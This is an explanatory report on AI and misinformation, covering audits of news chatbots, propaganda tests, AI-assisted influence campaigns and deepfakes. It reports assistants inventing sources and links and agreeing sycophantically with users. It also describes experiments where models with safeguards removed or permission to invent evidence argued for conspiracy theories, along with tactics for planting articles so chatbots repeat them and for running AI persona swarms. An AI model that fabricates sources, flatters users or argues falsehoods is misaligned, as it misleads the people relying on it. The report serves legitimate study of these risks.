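The audit recorded what the assistants wrote but could not show why they wrote it. The EBU and BBC toolkit, a companion guide to the errors, lists invented sources and links, an over-confident tone, and excessive sensitivity to how the user words a question, including sycophancy. Outdated information may well be an honest error. A link to an article that doesn't exist looks more like indifference, since an assistant with web access could have checked the link. Sycophancy can be functional deception if agreeing with the user's mistake earns more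 approval than correcting it.

The BBC had published an earlier round of the research in February 2025, and the second round found some improvement. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, when the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. Those figures describe assistants that are more than a year old. Meanwhile, the share of people using chatbots for news has reached 10% in the Reuters Institute's annual survey.

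More recent tests by others had mixed results. In Full Fact's ten-week study, models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. However, some presented outdated information as current, and one abandoned a coherent answer. When Full Fact (2026) separately asked about fakes and false claims circulating online, multiple models gave misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had already published a correction.

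An error rate also means little unless it is compared with the error rate of what people would use instead. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. Someone who switched from chatbots to search engines after reading about the EBU audit might therefore have been worse off on questions like these.

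### Conversational style and false health advice

The harm a false statement does depends partly on whether people believe it. Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State University tested whether a chatbot's manner affects this. McVerry (2026) describes their experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list, received an answer containing false information, and rated the chatbot's credibility. The chatbot was highly conversational with some participants and much less so with others.

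People who used the more conversational chatbot were more likely to find its information credible, even when it was blatantly wrong, as in an answer suggesting that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers think a conversational manner weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. If they are right, a developer could make an assistant's mistakes more dangerous by making it more conversational, even if its factual claims stayed the same.

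The researchers also compared four ways of prompting people to check the answer:

- no prompt at all
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people could click to see whether evidence supported the answer
- a button that they had to click before continuing

The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. These people were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked the button.

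People who choose to check an answer may already be suspicious of it, so the optional button probably looks more effective than it is. The compulsory button gives a fairer test because nobody could skip it. Each participant also had only one exchange with an unfamiliar assistant and no treatment decision to make. Someone with cancer might check more carefully, or might badly want the answer about ginger to be true.

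Sundar hopes that AI companies will build more checks like this into their products. In the experiment, the researchers knew which claims were false and could make sure the button gave the right verdict. A company would need a checker that works on questions nobody prepared in advance. If it had one, it could run the check before showing the answer.

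## Deliberate disinformation with generative AI

A propagandist has a goal, whereas a chatbot may misreport the news without one, and reaching that goal takes several steps. Suppose a group wants to start a run on a sound bank. It has to produce reports that the bank is failing, distribute them, get depositors to see them, and convince enough of those who do. The depositors then have to withdraw their money. Even a large number of convincing fake reports will not cause a run if nobody reads them.

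Generative AI makes the first stage much cheaper and the second somewhat cheaper. Its effect on later stages is harder to establish. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews many experiments in which AI-generated content changed people's beliefs, but finds only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, or that it works well there compared with human-written content.

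### Making the material

Scala (2026) points out in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* that AI makes it easier to write plausible text, translate it, adapt it to different audiences and invent people to post it. A platform that looks for copied text will catch a group that pastes the same paragraph into 500 posts, but it may miss a campaign that uses AI to word the same claim in 500 different ways.

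AI-written propaganda costs less to produce than conventional propaganda and is about as persuasive. In an experiment with 8,221 people cited by Bengio and colleagues, AI-written political propaganda moved readers by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda.

Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a real state-backed campaign that adopted AI. According to the summary in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), the campaign produced more articles once it used AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. This is better evidence than a laboratory imitation of propaganda, but it mostly concerns the first stage. The campaign might have expanded for other reasons at the same time. Survey participants also read articles because researchers give them the text, so the result doesn't show that the extra articles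 reached more readers.

Developers can make this stage harder by training their models to refuse. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But propagandists can use other developers' tools. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian group that the company had first exposed a year earlier. The group had returned to produce material aimed at Africa and the UK, and was using other companies' AI tools to make YouTube videos.

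### Distributing it and getting noticed

Operators still have to distribute the material, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. AI can save labour in distribution as well. In June 2026, the company described two clusters of accounts, likely from China, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports and to write code that would log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms. Some posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States.

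None of this guarantees an audience, so many campaigns try to exploit someone else's reputation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Its website carried a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, and dozens of articles under the names of people who hadn't written them. Fortune (2026) found that one listed author didn't know the site was using her name, and that other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank.

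A group could also use real news outlets to spread its claims. Suppose it invents a financial journalist, and several business sites publish her articles about the failing bank, while the group's fake accounts post the same claims on social media. The articles would probably reach more people than the posts, because the sites already have readers.

AI doesn't directly supply that kind of distribution, although it makes it easier to keep publishing articles under an invented journalist's name. Even so, the number of articles doesn't show how many people read them. An official denial is also ambiguous evidence of reach, since officials may deny a claim that few people have seen and so bring it to the attention of many more.

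Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies investigating influence operations found little evidence that people widely shared the content. They also cite an estimate that only about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. Both findings probably miss some cases. A company sees what its own users ask for, and it may catch careless operators more often than skilled ones. The 1% figure depends on someone recognizing AI content, which is difficult with ordinary text.

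### Planting material where chatbots will find it

In a newer tactic, propagandists can place a false article where a chatbot will find it and repeat it to users, which avoids some of the difficulty of finding readers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers what AI systems absorb and repeat to be a greater threat than what they create.

A false article can affect a chatbot's answers in two ways. If a developer trains a model on text that includes the article, the model may learn its claim. Researchers sometimes call this "grooming", and it takes time because the developer has to collect the text and train a new model. The faster way is through web search. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks about current events and summarize some of the results, so an article published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon. The article only has to outrank the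 few other pages about that question.

The best-known suspected attempt to spread disinformation through chatbots is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of sites named after the Russian word for truth. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that, according to NewsGuard, it aims to influence chatbots rather than sway people directly.

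Chatbots may cite such sites for reasons other than the flooding. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study in the Harvard Kennedy School's journal on misinformation, found little evidence that Russian actors had groomed the chatbots it tested. Another explanation it offers is "data voids", where reliable sources have written nothing about a question and a chatbot may cite a propaganda site because there is hardly anything else. Credible articles on neglected subjects would help with data voids, but developers would have to clean up their training data to deal with grooming. A propagandist can also exploit a void by inventing an event that no reliable source has had any reason to mention.

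*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026, for NPR) describes a similar case from the 2026 US congressional elections. Huo asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, with the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon describes itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but it had published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

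Ten websites posing as local news each promote a single Democrat in a competitive race. They belong to a group of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected. NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

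Every statement in the stories could be true, and McCann may well have had the most detailed plan. But the sites mislead readers about who is speaking, so Walter's question about disinformation, whether information comes from an honest source, fits this case better than checking each fact. The user also gets a one-sided selection without knowing it, which is what Walter meant by manipulation. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so the problem depends partly on how a company's system chooses its sources and is not inherent in AI answers.

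### Chatbots, search engines and foreign propaganda

People who distrust chatbots will mostly use search engines instead, and propagandists can plant material there too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test with NewsGuard in which chatbots did better than search engines. The test also covered the AI summaries that three of the four search engines show above their results. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). They collected the answers in July 2026.

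NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it opened by rejecting the false claim, analysed the claim or its source accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was muddled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and the summaries did so more than half the time overall. Google's summaries usually debunked the claim, Microsoft Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing did for fewer than half.

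For the comparison with ordinary search, NPR counted a failure only when the false story went entirely unchallenged. A search engine failed if every relevant result on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines by this standard, and AI summaries failed more often. The standard is lenient toward search engines, which makes the chatbots' better result more impressive. A page with one sound article among nine false ones passes, even if the user clicks on a false one.

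A table understates how bad some muddled answers were. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it; pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

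Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, but propagandists who plant material target questions that few other sources address. A working paper by Wack, one of the researchers NPR interviewed, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

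NPR also found that, in most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites about as often as search results linked to them. Claude's failed answers cited such sites more often than its other answers did. These sites may have caused the failures, or there may have been few good sources on those questions. In an example from NewsGuard, Copilot was asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. It repeated the false figure of eight million and cited AmigoNews, one of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

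The 2026 test was in English, and the results might be worse in other languages. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese.

An earlier audit by NewsGuard looks more alarming. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of questions in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, because they had begun to search the web. If the remaining answers all rejected the false claim, the share of good answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. Results varied by company, and Euronews (2025) notes that the French company Mistral's rate of repeating false claims was 37% in both years. The audit and the 2026 test used different questions and scoring, so comparing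 their figures can't show how much chatbots have improved.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Bengio and colleagues listed as an open question whether AI is equally good at creating true and false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

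The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table's last column gives the share of the model's checkable claims that were clearly false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Participants | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | False claims |
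|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about equally good at raising and lowering belief. Removing the safeguards made little difference, because the standard model promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. Although the average effects were similar, large shifts in the first experiment were more common when the model argued against a theory: 16% of those who heard the case against it moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

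Participants in these two experiments also rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory. A pooled analysis of all four experiments shows a slight difference in the opposite direction, so this finding is uncertain.

The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against one. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it once it presented accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect of the standard model. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, in which inaccurate claims added no persuasion. A persuader can usually find true facts on both sides of a political issue, but has far fewer to choose from when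 arguing for a false theory.

The remaining effect is harder to prevent because it can come from true statements. A model can truthfully mention that American intelligence agencies once secretly tested drugs on citizens, and leave the user to conclude that a quite different plot is plausible too. Costello and colleagues call this paltering.

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used newer models with their normal safeguards and gave them explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for a theory, and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when told to argue against one. About 41% of Claude's claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini, yet Claude raised belief at least as much as the others. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which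 it was told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points.

A developer can therefore train a capable model not to do this, though three of the four companies hadn't. The models in the experiment are no longer the newest, so the results are better evidence of what safeguards can achieve than of which company has the best ones today. Such training doesn't help against a propagandist who downloads a model and removes its safeguards.

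### Corrections and what people pass on

After each conversation that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second experiment, it ended 3 points below. One participant began 49% sure that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour, was 99% sure after the first conversation, and was 10% sure after the correction.

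These conditions are ideal for a correction, which came at once, reached everybody, and identified the source of the false claims as a liar. Victims of a real campaign may never see a correction, or may see it too late. For example, a depositor might withdraw money on Monday and learn only on Friday that the bank was sound.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After participants heard the case against their theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. Hearing the case for a theory had much less effect. With Claude and Grok, the share willing to publish a supporting post rose by less than nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant.

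Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, since sharing a falsehood can harm their reputation. If this holds outside the experiment, this caution would hinder campaigns that rely on converts to spread their message. It would offer less protection against campaigns to get people to act in private, such as by voting or moving their savings. The posts in the experiments were also imaginary. All the participants started out undecided, so the experiments don't show how much a chatbot could move someone who was already confident either way.

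Evidence is thinnest for the last stage, in which changed beliefs change events. To show that the false reports caused a run on the bank, an investigator would have to find out which depositors saw them and how many of them would have withdrawn their money anyway. Even the regulators who investigated Cambridge Analytica did not try to measure its effect on votes.

### How much AI adds

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, is a prominent sceptic. With Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, he has argued that the demand for misinformation and the means of distributing it matter more than the supply. If nine tenths of a campaign's budget goes on reaching people, making the text free cannot cut its costs by more than a tenth. The more recent *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) accepts that chatbots are persuasive, but calls this the "easy" part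 and getting someone's attention the difficult part.

One estimate he cites partly supports both sides. Zhongren Chen and colleagues calculated that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, a campaign using AI could persuade between a third more voters and about twice as many for the same money, so it would have a clear reason to use it. But the saving is much smaller than the near-zero cost of writing the messages would suggest, because reaching people is still expensive.

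Schroeder and colleagues worry about malicious AI swarms, which could get around the problem of attention. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that run an influence campaign together, keep up identities over time, divide the work and adapt to how people respond. Unlike an ordinary network of automated accounts, which repeats slogans, a swarm could join a depositors' forum months in advance, chat about mortgages and make friends. It would then already have an audience when it began to voice worries about the bank.

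A swarm might also change events without convincing many people of anything, by making it seem that everyone already agrees. Depositors who think their bank is sound may still withdraw their money if they believe other depositors are about to. Schroeder and colleagues, who write mainly about Mali and Ethiopia, give a similar reason why low internet use offers only partial protection. Only about 36% of people in the African region were online in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, but they include many of the journalists, politicians and religious leaders whose views reach everyone else by radio and word of mouth, and who might mistake a swarm's opinions for the public's.

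They acknowledge that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy and local knowledge while AI translates and maintains the fake identities. The Chinese accounts that asked for automated logins and invented immigrants already worked partly this way, although humans were plainly in charge and still had to write reports on their work.

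The two sides make different predictions that better data could test. If the sceptics are right, an outlet that doubles its output with AI should gain few readers, because its readers' time is limited. Readership figures would make Wack and colleagues' study much more informative. If the warning about swarms is right, coordinated personas should attract more real followers than the same number of unconnected fake accounts. Real members of the communities they join should also change what they say, compared with members of similar communities elsewhere. Platforms have the records to check this for networks they have already caught. Researchers could also run a closed forum with volunteers who agree to encounter some fake users, and vary the number of fake users and whether they work together.

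The absence of known swarms only weakly supports the sceptics, because an effective swarm would look like a group of ordinary people. It would be stronger evidence if investigators first showed that they could find test swarms they had planted.

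## How convincing fakes weaken recordings as evidence

Convincing fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them, because they give people a reason to doubt genuine recordings. Philosophers have mostly discussed this in connection with deepfakes, which are video or audio clips made or altered with machine learning, usually so that someone appears to say or do something they never did.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

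Most of what people know about public events comes from what others tell them. The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings help keep this testimony honest. Sometimes they correct it afterwards. President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, but in 1974 he had to hand over a tape from his own office on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks. Recordings also deter people from lying, since anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it.

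Rini considers deterrence the more important effect. She suspects that people give false accounts much less often than they did before recording became common, though she supports this with examples, not measurements. She worries less about people being fooled by fakes than about people learning to distrust all recordings after a few very public disputes over whether a recording is genuine. Witnesses would then have less reason to be careful, because they could dismiss any recording that contradicted them.

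A recording would then have about as much authority as a painting. Rini saw a nineteenth-century painting of a Greek temple in Sicily that didn't match her memory. A photograph settled the matter by showing that the painter had rearranged the view for a better composition. If anyone could generate a photograph of the temple from an impossible angle, a photograph would settle the matter only if she trusted whoever supplied it.

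### How a possible fake changes the odds

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis makes the related argument that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains that Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes, some of which have nearly the same colouring as the venomous coral snake. The colouring is a reliable warning where there are no king snakes, but a much weaker one where there are many, even on a snake that really is venomous.

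Some invented numbers make the argument more exact. Suppose that a rumour says a minister took a bribe in a hotel bar, and a voter thinks it equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, there is a probability of 0.5 that a genuine video will appear, since someone in the bar may have been filming. If it is false, only a fake could show the bribe, and f is the probability that someone will make and release a convincing one. By Bayes' rule, the voter who sees a video should believe the rumour with probability

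(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × f)

It may be easier to picture 1,000 rumours of this kind, half of them true:

| | Fakes rare (f = 0.01) | Fakes common (f = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| True rumours with a genuine video | 250 | 250 |
| False rumours with a fake video | 5 | 125 |
| Probability that the rumour is true, given a video | 98% | 67% |

The same 250 genuine videos appear in both columns. But a voter who watches one of them should be only 67% sure that it is genuine when fakes are common. The fakes have weakened the video as evidence without deceiving the voter.

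Fallis uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's measure of information, which depends on how far a signal shifts the probabilities. One bit is enough to settle a fifty-fifty question. Seeing the video provides about 0.86 bits when fakes are rare and 0.08 when they are common, less than a tenth as much.

The calculation assumes that nobody fakes a video of a bribe that really happened. If forgers were equally likely to fake a video whether or not the rumour was true, the voter's belief would fall to 71% instead of 67%, so fakes would still weaken the video as evidence.

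Because f is the chance that a fake would appear, it can be high even if no fake of this minister exists yet. Harris similarly argues that the probable existence of fakes is enough to threaten knowledge. He adds that the threat depends on what a video shows, since people are more likely to fake a politician uttering a slur than one uttering a platitude. If f is 0.001 for a video of the minister praising a new bridge, the voter can still be 99.8% sure that it is genuine. Fakes therefore do the most damage to the credibility of recordings that would embarrass someone powerful, which are often the most important ones.

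The voter can also be wrong about f. Someone who has read too many alarming articles may put it at 0.25 when it is really 0.01, and will then doubt genuine videos without good reason. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that any loss of trust weakens the justification that videos provide as a whole. That seems right if the distrust is reasonable. Unreasonable distrust helps the minister just as much, but the voter is then misjudging a video that is still equally good evidence.

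### The liar's dividend

Suppose the minister did take the bribe and the video is genuine. Denying it is nearly hopeless when fakes are rare, but when they are common, voters are only 67% sure before he has said anything. A voter who wants to be 90% sure before abandoning him will stay loyal once f passes about 0.06. In 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. The minister only has to remind voters that someone could have faked the video, without making a fake himself or proving that anyone else did.

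The same doubt also protects an innocent minister whom a forger has targeted, but he needs that protection only because fakes exist. The guilty minister is better off than he would have been without fakes.

In September 2025, reporters asked President Donald Trump about a video of someone dropping a bag from an upper window of the White House. His press team had already indicated that the video was genuine and showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump said it was probably AI and added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. The video mattered little, and his own staff had made the denial hard to believe. Someone facing a recording that could end their career would have a stronger motive to call it fake, and the denial would be easier to believe if the recording came from an anonymous source.

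People other than the person recorded can also dismiss a recording as fake. In late 2018, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some of his opponents said the video was a deepfake and he was dead. Rini reports that the video was probably genuine, since Bongo later reappeared, but that the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

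### Experiments on false claims of fakery

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether such claims work. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript. The other three experiments used only text.

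The politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is now to know what is true. Another blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. The researchers wrote these replies and told participants so afterwards. They measured support by asking whether participants would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

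The table gives the gain in support compared with saying nothing, in standard deviations, for the two experiments that used both text and video.

| Claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read about a scandal and heard no reply said they wouldn't support the politician. After a claim of fakery, the figure was 32% to 34%. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more favourable, so the claims did more than give loyal supporters an excuse.

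The arithmetic may explain why text was easier to dismiss. Anyone can type a false quotation, so readers probably start with a fairly high f for text. Suppose f is 0.1 for a written report and 0.01 for a video, and the politician's claim doubles both. Belief in the written report falls from 83% to 71%, while belief in the video falls only from 98% to 96%. If this explanation is right, claims of fakery should become more effective against video as more people believe that convincing fakes are common. The researchers mention another possible explanation. The politician only had to deny that the written story was true, but to dismiss the video he had to allege that it was a deepfake, which may have sounded less plausible.

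The one positive result for video came from the later experiment, in November 2022. By then only 8% of participants hadn't heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in February 2021. But the midterm elections had just taken place, which may have made people more willing to rally behind their party, and the participants came from a different survey company. Video generators have also improved greatly since the two experiments. The failure of most claims against video is therefore weak evidence about what would happen today.

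It is also unclear whether the claims worked by making people doubt the scandal, as the arithmetic implies. Three of the experiments found no significant change in belief, possibly because the question was ambiguous. In the last one, Schiff and colleagues asked directly whether the politician had made the remark. Of those who heard no reply from the politician, 44% believed the remark was real, compared with 35% or 36% of those who heard a claim of fakery. Some people may have viewed the politician more favorably for other reasons, such as admiring someone who stands up to the press.

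The excuse of fakery may also be no better than an ordinary lie. In one experiment, claiming that nobody can know what is true won more support than an apology did (by 0.10 standard deviations), but its advantage over a plain denial was not statistically significant. Politicians were denying true stories long before deepfakes. The new excuse may matter most against a clear recording, where a plain denial used to be useless, but the experiments found the least effect there. In a further test, a fact-check could eliminate the gain in support, which is encouraging if fact-checkers can establish what happened and voters listen to them.

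### Staging and editing before AI

Habgood-Coote (2023) objects in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that recordings were never as reliable as the argument assumes. In 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He made them by photographing the streets, posing actors separately, replacing their heads with those of real Communards and painting over the joins. Film-makers staged naval battles of the Spanish-American War of 1898 with toy boats. Newspaper printers of the period routinely retouched photographs, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody "fakes".

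This history changes the starting point of the calculation. If f was already 0.1 before deepfakes, the voter could be only 83% sure of a video then, and a rise to 0.25 lowers belief by 17 percentage points instead of 31. To rule out any loss, Habgood-Coote would have to show that convincing fakes are no more likely now than they used to be. Appert needed actors, several photographs and skilled retouching, whereas a video generator needs only a written description. Habgood-Coote argued that most deepfakes were crude and that good ones took a lot of skill, but those remarks date from 2022 and early 2023.

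He is more persuasive when he says that deepfakes make a difference of degree and not of kind. Rini, by contrast, describes recordings as losing a special status and becoming one more form of testimony. In the calculation, belief falls gradually as f rises, and the video stops being evidence of the bribe only when f reaches 0.5, when a false rumour is as likely to come with a video as a true one. But a difference of degree can be large, and a court that would convict at 98% should not convict at 67%.

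### Trusting the source instead of the image

Habgood-Coote also argues that people never relied on the image alone. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, made and maintained it, even without thinking about them. Similarly, someone who believes a news photograph depends on a profession that punishes faking. American newspapers created that profession deliberately. In the 1880s, "fake" was a neutral word for a journalistic technique, and by the late 1890s it had become an insult that reporters, and later press photographers, used against colleagues who broke the rules.

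The calculation supports him here, because f can differ from one source to another. A newspaper that checks its videos and dismisses staff who fake them may have an f of 0.01, while an anonymous account has an f of 0.25. The voter should then be 98% sure of a video from the newspaper and 67% sure of an identical one from the account. Better fakes need not make the voter less sure of the newspaper's video if the newspaper can still find out where its videos come from.

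But many important recordings come from people without a reputation to protect. In 2018, a Japanese reporter accused a senior finance official, Junichi Fukuda, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, and she released an audio recording from her phone. Fukuda replied that he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, since he only heard his own voice through his body. The public didn't believe him, and he soon resigned. Today he could say that she had generated the recording, and people would have to decide whether to believe her, which the recording had made unnecessary in 2018.

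Nixon's tape was different. It came from his own office and he had every reason to suppress it, so nobody could plausibly say that his enemies had made it. Having to rely on sources therefore mostly burdens accusers who are less powerful than the people they accuse. Rini makes a similar point about the phone videos Black Americans have used to show police brutality to a disbelieving public.

A newspaper could vouch for such a video after investigating it, for example by looking for other recordings of the same event. In 2016, a reporter said that Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed her arm. The campaign replied that not a single camera had captured it, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. Several pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence. When f is 0.25, a video is twice as likely to appear if the rumour is true as if it is false,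 so each independent video doubles the odds. About six would make a voter as sure as a single video did when f was 0.01. But Rini points out that a forger with the right tools can quickly produce a second angle to go with the first, so videos from different angles may not be independent.

### Whether people will adapt as they did to photo editing

People have coped with cheap, familiar photo-editing software for decades, but Rini argues that they did so partly by asking for video. Their experience may therefore be a poor guide to whether they can adapt to deepfakes. In 2019, when a photograph circulated of Joe Biden apparently sucking his wife's finger at a campaign event, a journalist who wondered whether it was genuine looked for a video. People who doubt a video have no obvious next thing to ask for. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) quotes Rini as saying, "We're falling down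 one ledge at a time," and suggests that 3D video might be used to check doubtful videos while it remains hard to fake.

Voters can adapt by learning to estimate f correctly. A voter who does this won't be fooled by a fake or talked out of good evidence by a liar. But in the example, the correct estimate is 0.25 and the correct belief is 67%. Judging probabilities better can't restore the 98%, because the video no longer provides that information. It has to come from somewhere else, such as a trusted source, other witnesses, a reliable way to detect fakes, or a checkable record of where the video came from.

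Some philosophers think the loss will be small. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that deepfakes may make people mistake more fakes for genuine recordings, but argues that the threat might still be negligible. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that deepfakes' power to do major harm is highly conditional in democracies with sophisticated mass media. In the calculation, the loss is small if f rises only from 0.01 to 0.02. Belief then falls from 98% to 96%, which hardly anyone would notice. The disagreement is largely about how large f is for different subjects and sources, which researchers would have to measure.

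### Whether it happened and whether a machine made it

So far the question has been whether a recording shows something that really happened. Walter's third category combines this with the question of whether an AI made the item. The answers often go together, but all four combinations are possible:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Made by people** | A bystander's unedited video of a flood | The film of naval battles with toy boats |
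| **Made by AI** | A correct AI-written report of a council vote | A generated video of a bribe that never took place |

A reader who used a perfect detector of AI-made material to judge what was true would be wrong about both the toy boats and the report of the council vote. The detector would not flag the toy boats, but it would flag the report, although every word of it was true.

Knowing that AI made something is still useful, but more so for video than for text. Camera footage is evidence of a bribe because the camera recorded what happened in the bar. A generated video doesn't record what happened there, so a voter who learns that AI made it should stop treating it as a recording, even if the bribe took place. A written report isn't a recording, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Its accuracy depends on where the facts came from and whether anyone checked them. Someone who learns that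 an AI wrote the report of the council vote has a reason to look at the minutes, but no proof that the report is wrong.

Sometimes it matters who made something even when its accuracy is not in doubt. Someone who receives a letter of apology could feel cheated to learn that a chatbot wrote it, even if the letter described the quarrel correctly.

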